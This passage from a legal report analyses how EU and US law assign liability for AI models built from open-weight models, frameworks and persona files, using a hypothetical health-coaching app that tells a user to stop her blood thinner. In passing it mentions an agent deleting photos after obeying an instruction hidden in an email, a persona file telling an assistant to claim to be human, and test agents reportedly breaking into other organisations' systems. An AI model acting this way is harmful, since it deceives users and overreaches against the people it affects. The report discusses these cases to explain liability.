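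An employer who loads a recruiter persona into an assistant and uses it to select staff has changed the system's purpose, but someone who only publishes the persona has not obviously done so. The test takes little account of how dangerous a persona is. A careful, polite recruiter persona can bring a system under the high-risk rules, while telling the health coach never to refer users to a doctor makes it far more dangerous without changing its purpose.

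### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies to a much wider range of assistants. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction starts. There is an exception when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* advises reading it narrowly. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in generated text, images, audio and video. Deployers have fewer duties, mainly to label deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest.

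In an open stack, the disclosure duty usually falls on the integrator. If a companion app uses a downloaded persona file containing instructions to claim to be human, the integrator must prevent the deception, while the persona's author has no duty under Article 50.

The Commission's guidelines set a higher standard for agents. An agent that makes bookings or writes emails should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. When a provider can't predict whom the agent will contact, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. This works well for a commercial agent but could fail to cover a home installation of OpenClaw. If the software counts only as a component and its owner is acting privately, it is hard to identify anyone with a duty to tell the recipients of the agent's emails that they are dealing with an AI.

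National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The AI Office is responsible only where the same company provides both the system and its general-purpose model, or where the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities will therefore mostly handle assistants that combine one company's application with an unrelated developer's model. The maximum fines are the same as for model providers, and authorities can consider whether a company is small.

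### Current dates and the gap below high risk

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates after the Omnibus.

| From | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, including disclosure under Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Further prohibitions; marking of output for generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
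| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that fall under EU safety law |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. These standards matter to small integrators because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the rules they cover. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Under the postponement, a company that turned a general assistant into a recruiting tool in December 2026 would have almost a year before the high-risk duties applied.

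The health-coaching company may never have those duties. Annex III doesn't list health coaching, so the app would be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an independent assessment. An app that encourages exercise probably wouldn't be a medical device, but one that the company intends to guide medication decisions probably would. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, calling the product a wellness app wouldn't help much if its advertising invited questions about prescriptions.

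If the app is not high-risk, the AI Act requires little from the company beyond disclosure. It does not make the company test the fine-tune, leave the safety filter on or keep logs that would allow a replay. Article 5 prohibits harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but bad medical advice is not necessarily either. The app could clearly identify itself as AI in every conversation and tell a customer to stop taking her blood thinner, and the company could still have complied fully with the Act. Other safety and consumer laws may apply, and the customer may have a claim for compensation.

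The high-risk category depends on a list of purposes, but the experiments on fine-tuning, personas and harnesses show that an assistant's behaviour can become more dangerous without any change of purpose. The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas, and a health coach or companion doesn't fit easily into any of them. Still, there is a reasonable case for keeping the category narrow, because most assistants do little harm and a conformity assessment for each one would be hardest on small companies and volunteers. A more modest reform would require every provider of a consumer assistant to test the finished product for foreseeable serious harm. That would have caught the fault in the health-coaching app without subjecting its maker to the whole high-risk regime.

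### Whether the scheme fits agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission takes the preliminary view that the existing definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover agents. The definition of a deployer partly supports this view because it requires only authority over the use of a system, so a business can't escape the role by arguing that its agent chose each step independently.

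Gardhouse and colleagues accept that most agents are AI systems but doubt the Act's other assumptions, which they take to be that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each person has a distinct role. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. After improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A conformity assessment based on the first office would have been a poor guide to how the system behaved in the second. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which is hard to assess when a task has no single correct result.

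Schnurr sees a problem with Article 25's assumption that someone changes a system's purpose. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to deal with her inbox, and it finds several job applications, ranks them and rejects the weakest. The agent has done what a recruitment system does, but nobody decided to use it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that the rule on changed purpose is poorly suited to such cases and asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the operator.

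Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, if the provider sold the agent as suitable for any office task, the agent would already have been high-risk and the provider would have had the duties from the beginning. This makes sense for a company that sells a complete agent, since it can restrict what the agent does with job applications. It works less well if the café owner assembled the agent from a free framework and downloaded weights, because the framework's maintainers may have supplied only a component and the model developer only a model. She would then be the most likely provider, although she may know less than any of them about how the agent works.

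Schnurr's hospital example shows a similar difficulty with systems that depend on one another. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the scores to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. A routine update makes the first system more accurate but changes the distribution of its scores, so the second may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. If the first system's provider had planned for the update in its conformity assessment, the update would probably not count as a substantial modification of either system. An assistant that calls a hosted model has the same weakness, because the developer can update the model without changing anything in the integrator's application.

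## EU product liability for software and its parts

An injured customer's main claim under EU law comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024); the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. The Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software, so she needn't prove that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

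The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The published text set the start a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that a correction made it a day earlier. Older products stay under the old law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) suggests that any later update might bring an older product under the new rules, but the Directive's recitals (its introductory explanations) support this only for substantial modifications. An assistant launched in the summer of 2026 may therefore stay under the old law until the company makes a major change, such as switching to a much riskier model.

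### What counts as a product

Software is a product whether it runs on the customer's phone, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a subscription service. The recitals list applications and AI systems as examples, so the health-coaching app qualifies.

The Directive does not treat information as a product, and its recitals give the content of e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. The company might argue that its app only supplied bad information, as a book about medicines might, but this argument is weak because, according to the recitals, software can cause damage "through its execution". The app generated its advice by running a model on the customer's question, whereas a book contains the same text for every reader. Defendants will probably still try the argument, because the Directive has no specific rule on wrong answers.

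A component is any item, tangible or intangible, that someone builds into a product or connects to it. That probably includes model weights, although they are not a program in themselves. It's less clear whether a persona file counts, because it is only text.

A hosted model can also be a component. The Directive covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product can't perform one of its functions, though it doesn't cover services in general. An integrator can therefore be liable for a closed model that its app calls over the internet as well as for weights it has downloaded. Ordinary internet access is not a related service, but if an app's safety filter runs on a remote server and the app answers without the filter whenever the connection fails, the app itself could be defective.

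### Which losses the Directive covers

Only natural persons can claim compensation, although an insurer that has paid for someone's treatment can sometimes take over that person's claim. The Directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

| What an assistant does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a customer to stop her medicine, and she has a stroke | Yes | Personal injury, including medical costs and lost income |
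| Causes a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes | Also personal injury |
| Deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost | Destruction of private data |
| Deletes a freelancer's client files | No | The owner uses the data for work |
| Commits its user to an unwanted sponsorship | No | Purely financial loss |
| Rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity | No | Discrimination on its own |
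| Publishes its user's private emails | No | Infringement of privacy on its own |

If a faulty agent wrecks a laptop that its owner uses both at home and for work, EU product liability law covers the laptop but not files that the owner uses even partly for work. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) explains for Austrian software makers that member states can't cap a manufacturer's total liability and that the old 500-euro deductible for property damage disappears.

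The Directive therefore fits a health coach better than an agent with access to someone's email and bank account. An agent's mistakes are often unwanted purchases, contracts or disclosures, which cause no injury and destroy nothing. The victim has to rely on other law, such as contract, data protection or negligence.

### What makes an assistant defective

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public at large is entitled to expect or as the law requires. What the public may expect depends on how the manufacturer presents the product, who it is for and how people will foreseeably use it, including misuse that isn't unreasonable. For example, customers of an AI fitness coach will predictably ask it about their prescriptions, even if the company intended it to discuss only exercise.

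A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that the app "does not give medical advice" would do little to protect a company whose app regularly gives such advice. The company also can't defend itself by saying that language models are unpredictable because, according to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

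Poor security can be a defect too, and the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because an attacker exploited it. Suppose a commercial agent follows a hostile instruction hidden in an email and deletes its owner's photos. Without finding the attacker, the owner can claim against the company that sold the agent. She would still have to show that the public is entitled to expect better resistance to such attacks, which is debatable while they succeed against many agents.

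Courts will also have to decide how many errors the law allows an assistant. In the invented replays of the health-coaching conversation, the app gave the dangerous advice 600 times in 1,000, which is hard to defend. With the original weights and without the harmful line in the persona file, it still gave that advice 20 times in 1,000. The Directive sets no acceptable error rate. A kettle handle that snapped once in fifty uses would surely be defective, and the same could be true of a health app that gives potentially fatal advice that often. The maker of a general chatbot could more plausibly argue that the public knows such systems make mistakes.

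A safer competing product or a later, safer version of the same product doesn't by itself prove a defect. The customer could still use a better model's results as evidence of what was possible.

### Who can be sued

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents it as their own by putting their name or trademark on it. The recitals also treat the provider of an AI system under the AI Act as a manufacturer. The health-coaching company meets the definition in several ways, although it trained no model and wrote little of the code.

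A business that builds an assistant for its own use can also be a manufacturer. A clinic that assembled a similar assistant from free parts and used it with patients would be putting a product into service. A business that only uses someone else's finished product doesn't become a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser is still liable for mistakes in the letters under ordinary rules.

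The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for defective components that it built in or agreed to include, whoever made them. The customer can therefore sue the company without finding out which of the weights, the framework or the persona file was at fault. Because the company sold them all as one product, the replays matter much less to her claim than to any later dispute between the company and its suppliers.

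A manufacturer doesn't consent to a component merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. A company that sells an agent would not usually be liable for a skill that a user installed from a stranger's page, but it could be if it presented the skill as part of the agent. The recitals give a similar example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another firm. The television's manufacturer is liable for the app alongside the firm that made it.

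The customer can also sue the manufacturer of a defective component if the component made the whole product defective. The component's manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the fault lay in the finished product's design or in the product manufacturer's instructions to it. A model developer could use this defence by pointing out that the company had switched off the safety filter.

If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, and in some cases a company that handles its warehousing and shipping. A distributor becomes liable if the customer asks it to identify a responsible business in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. Online marketplaces can be liable in the same way, but only if they make an average consumer think that they, or a trader under their control, supply the product.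 A public repository of free models would probably not meet that condition.

### People who modify a product

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Product safety law may define what is substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification has to meet two conditions:

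- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee
- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk

This test fits fine-tuning better than the European Commission's one-third rule for model providers, because it depends on risk rather than the amount of computing. A company that sold a fine-tune that refused far fewer dangerous requests could become a manufacturer after only a few hours of training. But the developer of an open-weight model expects people to fine-tune it. If the developer anticipated weaker refusals in its risk assessment, the company could argue that its change was not substantial. Even so, the company might still count as a manufacturer, because anyone who develops a product and sells it under their own name is one.

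According to Januschewsky, anyone who copies an open-source project, alters it and supplies it to customers as their own product should assume that they are the manufacturer. A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. This may be straightforward for software with separate modules, but a fine-tuner who has adjusted all of a model's weights will struggle to identify any part that the training did not affect.

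### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person usually knows far less than the company about how an assistant works. Once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A saved conversation and a doctor's report might be enough, and the company could then have to hand over its logs, settings, test results and full system prompt. The court can protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present technical material in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. Companies can request evidence from claimants too, such as the rest of the customer's chat history.

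Reed Smith calls the Directive's disclosure rule a significant change for countries where courts have traditionally ordered little disclosure. The rule would help claimants less in getting evidence from the rest of an open stack, because the Directive leaves disclosure by non-parties to national law. The volunteer who made the fine-tune may be the only person who knows what its training data contained.

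The Directive also eases the customer's burden of proof. In each of these situations, the court makes a presumption that the company can try to rebut.

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as required | The app was defective |
| The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The app was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm | The app was defective |
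| The app was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The app was defective, the defect caused the harm, or both |

The last presumption is likely to matter most for AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of a complex technology, and a link that depends on the inner workings of an AI system as an example of a complex causal link. The customer doesn't have to explain how the system works or how its characteristics make her case hard to prove, but she must show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The burden therefore doesn't pass to the company merely because its product contains a language model.

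In the health-coaching case, she may not need that presumption. The conversation and a few replays would be good evidence of a defect, and a stroke is a typical result of stopping a medicine that prevents clots. The company could still try to prove that she would have stopped taking the medicine anyway.

A breach of the AI Act helps her case only if the rule broken was meant to prevent her kind of injury. For example, if the company hadn't told her she was talking to a machine, that would hardly show that the app was medically unsafe. If the app were a high-risk system, a breach of the Act's accuracy or logging requirements would help her much more, but those requirements don't apply yet.

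### Updates and the manufacturer's defences

Manufacturers could traditionally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product left their control. The Directive keeps this defence but restricts it for digital products. A manufacturer remains liable for a later defect caused by its software, an update, a related service or a missing safety update, if that cause is within its control. It has that control while it can supply updates itself or through someone else.

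The health-coaching company runs its app as an online service and can change it every day. If the app was safe at launch and a new model later made it dangerous, the company would be liable for the harm that followed. It would also be liable if it built on a hosted model and the provider's changes made the app dangerous, even if the company hadn't changed its own code.

It is less clear whether a developer that has published weights still controls them. On a literal reading of the Directive, the ability to release a safer version might be enough to keep the old one within the developer's control. But the recitals exclude cases where supplying or installing an update is beyond the manufacturer's control, such as when the owner doesn't install an available update. An integrator that ignored a safer release could therefore hardly blame the developer for the consequences. The Directive itself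 doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates.

Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. Researchers had shown by 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the health-coaching company could not claim that this danger was undiscoverable. The defence would have had a better chance with emergent misalignment before researchers reported it in 2025. If a manufacturer keeps control of a product, discoveries made after launch also count, so a company with an online app has to follow the research.

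The customer normally has three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and whom she could hold liable. Her right to sue ends altogether ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for some injuries that emerge slowly. A substantial modification to the product starts a new ten-year period.

### The exclusion for free and open-source software

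The Directive leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply non-commercially. According to the recitals, this is meant to avoid hampering innovation and research. Writing or contributing to such software does not count as making it available on the market. Uploading it to an open repository does not count either, unless the upload is part of a commercial activity.

Free software becomes commercial if the supplier charges for it, or requires personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Non-profit organisations are generally outside the rules unless they supply software commercially.

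A business that builds excluded software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software, rather than its author. The business therefore can't defend itself by proving that the fault was in a free component. This is the most important rule for an open assistant stack because it directs the victim's claim to the contributor that chose the parts and earns money from them.

The exclusion may not cover every openly released AI model. The recitals describe free and open-source software as software with openly shared source code that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute. A court might decide that models released without their training code, or under licences that restrict their use, don't qualify. A hobbyist who gives away a fine-tune under a restrictive licence would still have a defence, because a manufacturer is not liable for a product that it never placed on the market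 or put into service, and the Directive defines both as commercial acts.

The harder question is whether a large company acts commercially when it publishes model weights for free. The Directive supports both answers.

The case against liability starts with the rule that uploading software to an open repository doesn't normally count as making it available on the market. The recitals mention a price and personal data as signs of commercial supply, and a developer that lets anyone download its weights anonymously receives neither. If every free release by a company were commercial, the open-source exclusion would hardly protect the many companies whose employees write open-source software. Even if the developer weren't liable, victims could still sue the business that built the model into a product.

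The case for liability is that free supply can still be commercial. The Directive defines making a product available to include free supply, and its recitals give the example of products that companies give away in a sponsoring campaign, which still has "an economic or business character". A company may release weights to attract customers to its cloud service, weaken a competitor or recruit researchers. The recitals also treat non-profit organisations as generally non-commercial but contain no such presumption for companies. The AI Act indirectly supports this case because it imposes duties on providers who give open models away, although it too covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity.

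The argument for liability seems stronger when the release is closely tied to a business, such as when the company sells hosted access to the same model. It is weaker for a research prototype unconnected to anything the company sells. Januschewsky, writing about a free tool on a company's website, tentatively concludes that the business context matters more than the fact that the tool is free. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

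Even if the release was commercial, the customer would have to show that the model itself was defective. In the health-coaching case, the developer would reply that the volunteer's training introduced the defect. The customer could respond that the developer's licence allowed anyone to modify the model. Under the Directive, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorised or consented to it, and the manufacturer then stays liable for the resulting defects. But if a general licence were enough, open-weight developers would be liable for defects from anyone's fine-tuning, even if it was reckless. A court could avoid this result by requiring consent to the particular modification. The recitals give some support to this reading for components, since merely making it possible to add a component isn't consent, but they don't mention licences.

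### Several defendants, recourse and contracts

If several businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, so the customer can collect the whole sum from any of them. The company can't reduce what it owes her by showing that a third party, such as the persona author, contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if she was partly at fault. It might argue that she was careless to stop a prescribed medicine without asking her doctor, even though the assistant it sold her had instructions never to refer users to a doctor.

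No contract can limit or exclude a business's liability to the injured person, not even the terms she accepted when she installed the app.

A company that has paid compensation can seek recourse from others that are liable under the Directive, and national law governs how much it recovers. It has no such right against someone the Directive does not cover. A claim against the volunteer, if one exists at all, would have to come from ordinary national law, and the company would have to overcome the disclaimer in the licence.

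A manufacturer that builds a software component into its product can agree by contract not to recover its losses from the component's maker, if the maker was a microenterprise or small enterprise (broadly, one with fewer than 50 employees) when it placed the component on the market. Linked companies count towards the maker's size, so a large group can't qualify by publishing through a tiny subsidiary. Even with such an agreement, an injured person can still sue the small firm directly.

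This waiver matters to a small firm that sells a connector or publishes free software as part of its business. It isn't clear whether the standard disclaimer in an open-source licence is enough, because the Directive requires the other manufacturer to have agreed by contract to waive its right. An explicit clause would remove that doubt. Unpaid volunteers don't need one for claims under the Directive, since they aren't liable under it.

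### Who pays in the health-coaching case

Suppose the company first sold the app in a country that has adopted the new rules, after they took effect, and the customer was not at fault. Her loss of 100,000 euros consists of medical costs and lost income.

| Contributor | Position under the Directive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small company | Liable for the full 100,000 euros | Built the app from the parts and sold it under its own name |
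| Volunteer fine-tuner | Outside | Gave the fine-tune away, with no commercial activity |
| Framework maintainers | Outside if their project is non-commercial | Published free software |
| Persona author | Probably outside | Published free text without any business |
| Model developer | Disputed | Gave the weights away, perhaps commercially, and others changed them |

The company pays and cannot be sure of recovering the money from anyone else. It was in the best position to prevent the harm and insure against it, which makes this less harsh than it may sound.

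However, the result depends on the company being able to pay, and the Directive doesn't require it to have insurance. If the company is insolvent, the customer can't claim against the volunteer under the Directive instead. Member states may use compensation schemes in such cases, but they don't have to. The Directive leaves fault-based national law in place, so she might still sue the volunteer for negligence, but that would help her only if the volunteer had money.

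She would be worse off if she had assembled the same assistant at home, because nobody would have sold her the finished product and the Directive would not cover most of the people who supplied its parts. The model developer might then be the only defendant she could sue under the Directive, and only if its free release counted as commercial activity.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished, according to Reed Smith. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and that Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament later that month. Austria still had no government bill on 4 December. The table combines these reports, and some of the other countries may have made progress since the summer.

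| Latest reported stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

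If a country is late in writing the Directive into national law, victims there generally can't rely on it against a private company. The older national law applies in the meantime, and courts interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can. Two customers injured by the same app could therefore have different rights if they live in different countries.

National laws adopted under the Directive should be nearly identical, since it forbids states to be stricter or more lenient except where it says otherwise. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that the German law keeps the exclusion for non-commercial open-source software. Countries may differ on the defence for undiscoverable defects, which Finland excludes and Germany keeps for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed less demanding wording for the presumption that applies when proof is too difficult,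 which could make it easier for victims to use. Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows this and thinks courts may have to decide.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to produce evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a provider's fault had caused the harm. The directive could have helped people whose losses the product liability rules leave out, such as victims of discrimination.

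The Commission announced in February 2025 that it expected to drop the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal that October. In December, the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). Fault-based claims therefore depend on each country's tort law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

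The dispute returned after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during tests. In a debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, where everyone would expect the manufacturer to pay.

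Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal by saying that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability.

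Kokalari's argument doesn't resolve the complaint about compensation. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told Soares's publication that fines can punish a company without paying its victims. But van Sparrentak's comparison is out of date for many consumer products. Under the new Directive, a company that sells an AI app is liable for injuries caused by defects in the app on much the same terms as a company that sells chargers.

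The break-ins that revived the debate expose a gap in the Directive. The victims were organisations, which can't claim under it, and a model still in testing may not yet be on the market. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, described members' concern that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected from such experiments. A new fault-based liability law could help those victims, but it would do less for the customer of the health-coaching app, who already has a strict liability claim against the company that sold it.

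## How US courts and legislatures assign liability along the chain

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's new product liability directive. Someone injured by an AI assistant relies mainly on tort law, which judges in each state have developed case by case. The injured person can sue several contributors at once, basing some claims on what a contributor did and others on what it supplied. In an open stack, people who give their components away are largely outside product liability, but they still have to take reasonable care.

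### The claims open to an injured person

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Whom it may reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care, and this caused her injury | Any contributor, paid or unpaid |
| Defective design | The design made the product unreasonably dangerous and caused her injury | Commercial suppliers |
| Failure to warn | A proper warning would have prevented her injury | Commercial suppliers, and others if they were negligent |
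| Component-parts liability | The part was defective, or its maker took a substantial role in building it into a defective product | Suppliers of models and middleware |
| Agency | Someone caused the harm while acting on another's behalf | Businesses that delegate work, and sometimes the suppliers that do it |

In a negligence claim, the careless part of the defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, as Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If a developer skipped a safety test, the claimant must show that the test would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard that would have protected her. Courts sometimes relax this requirement, for example by presuming that people would have followed a proper warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), an appeals court went further and said that if an act is negligent because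 it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused the accident.

The duty of care is broadest for physical injury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Without that change, someone whose agent signs an unwanted contract may have no negligence claim.

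A design claim concerns the product rather than its maker's conduct, but the evidence is often similar. Under one of California's standard jury instructions, the claimant must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious the harm was, how likely it was, and whether a safer design was feasible and affordable.

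Courts disagree about whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court decided in 2025 that the ride-hailing app Lyft is one. In 2023 a California state court held that social media platforms are not, but it let negligence claims against them continue. A federal court in California accepted that some of the platforms' design features could count as products. Claims about design can succeed at trial. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that the first of the social media cases to reach a jury ended with compensatory and punitive damages against Meta and Google, after the judge ruled that Section 230, which gives platforms immunity for users' content, did not cover design choices.

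### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Ramakrishnan calls *Garcia* the first major tort suit over chatbots built on general-purpose language models. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using the Character.AI app in April 2023. The app lets people talk to artificial characters and was then rated suitable for children 12 and older. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app, withdrew from other activities and believed that a character he had fallen in love with was real. He died by suicide in February 2024.

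Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google that October. The founders had developed language models at Google, which had cited its safety policies in refusing to release their chatbot, LaMDA. They left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied it with cloud computing, and in 2024 Google licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders.

The main ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida in May 2025. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. The judge did not find anyone liable, because at that stage a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

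The defendants argued that the app was a service rather than a product. Courts generally don't treat words, ideas or information as products, but Garcia also complained about design choices. The app didn't check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and the company had given its characters human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from design defects, rather than from ideas or expressions in the app.

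That distinction is awkward to apply to an assistant that gives dangerous advice, because the advice consists of words. A claimant would be safer arguing that the company switched off a filter than objecting to a particular sentence the assistant produced.

The defendants also raised a First Amendment free-speech defense. The court accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining why words generated by a language model are expressive. A later court could still decide that they are.

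On negligence, the court found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants were in a position to control. An open-weight developer can't recall downloaded copies, but it can test the model and decide whether to release it.

### Google as the maker of a component

Garcia's claim against Google is particularly relevant to open stacks because Google hadn't offered the app to the public. Under the Florida rule the court applied, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google originally built the model behind the app and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The court held that these allegations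 were enough to plead both grounds for liability.

The court rejected a broader version of her argument, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. This reasoning probably doesn't help open-weight developers much. The court was describing a company that copies an idea, which it compared to a generic drug manufacturer copying another company's label, whereas someone who downloads weights runs the model that the developer made.

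The rule on integration is more helpful to model developers. The court cited an earlier case in which a company's work designing car seats with a car manufacturer did not count as substantial participation in integrating them. A developer that only uploads a model file does less than that, so it would usually be liable as a component maker only if the model itself was defective.

Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. This claim required her to show that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. The court found her allegations sufficient, partly because Google had tailored its services to the company. It contrasted this with *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where terrorists had used platforms open to everyone. A public release of model weights is much closer to the Twitter case.

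Google denied making any part of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. No jury considered the question. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) describes an agreement "in principle" that covered several similar suits.

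Other courts can still cite the 2025 ruling, but it does not bind them because it is one trial judge's decision under Florida law.

### When a supplier acts as its customer's agent

Agency law can make a business liable for what others do on its behalf. A delivery company, for example, is usually liable when its driver injures someone on the job. This rule is hard to apply to software because an AI agent has no legal duties of its own to breach. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a tort.

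Derek Mobley applied without success for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, he sued the software company for discrimination based on race, age and disability under federal laws that apply to employers and their agents. In 2024 a federal trial court in California let claims against Workday as an agent continue because employers had allegedly delegated to it part of their traditional role of screening and rejecting applicants.

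Workday was the alleged agent in *Mobley*, and in 2024 the court only refused to dismiss the claims against it. Hilbert wrongly describes the company as a principal that was "held liable" for its agent. The courts in both *Mobley* and *Garcia* assumed the allegations were true, and neither ruling binds other courts.

The agency theory in *Mobley* could reach a company that runs a recruitment assistant for employers and effectively rejects applicants for them. It doesn't fit a volunteer who uploads a fine-tune as well, because an agent agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control, and the volunteer and the employer may not even know of each other. The theory also depends on the wording of discrimination laws, so it does little to help someone who receives dangerous medical advice.

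### California's AB 316

A defendant might also try to blame the assistant. After Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount retroactively, the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

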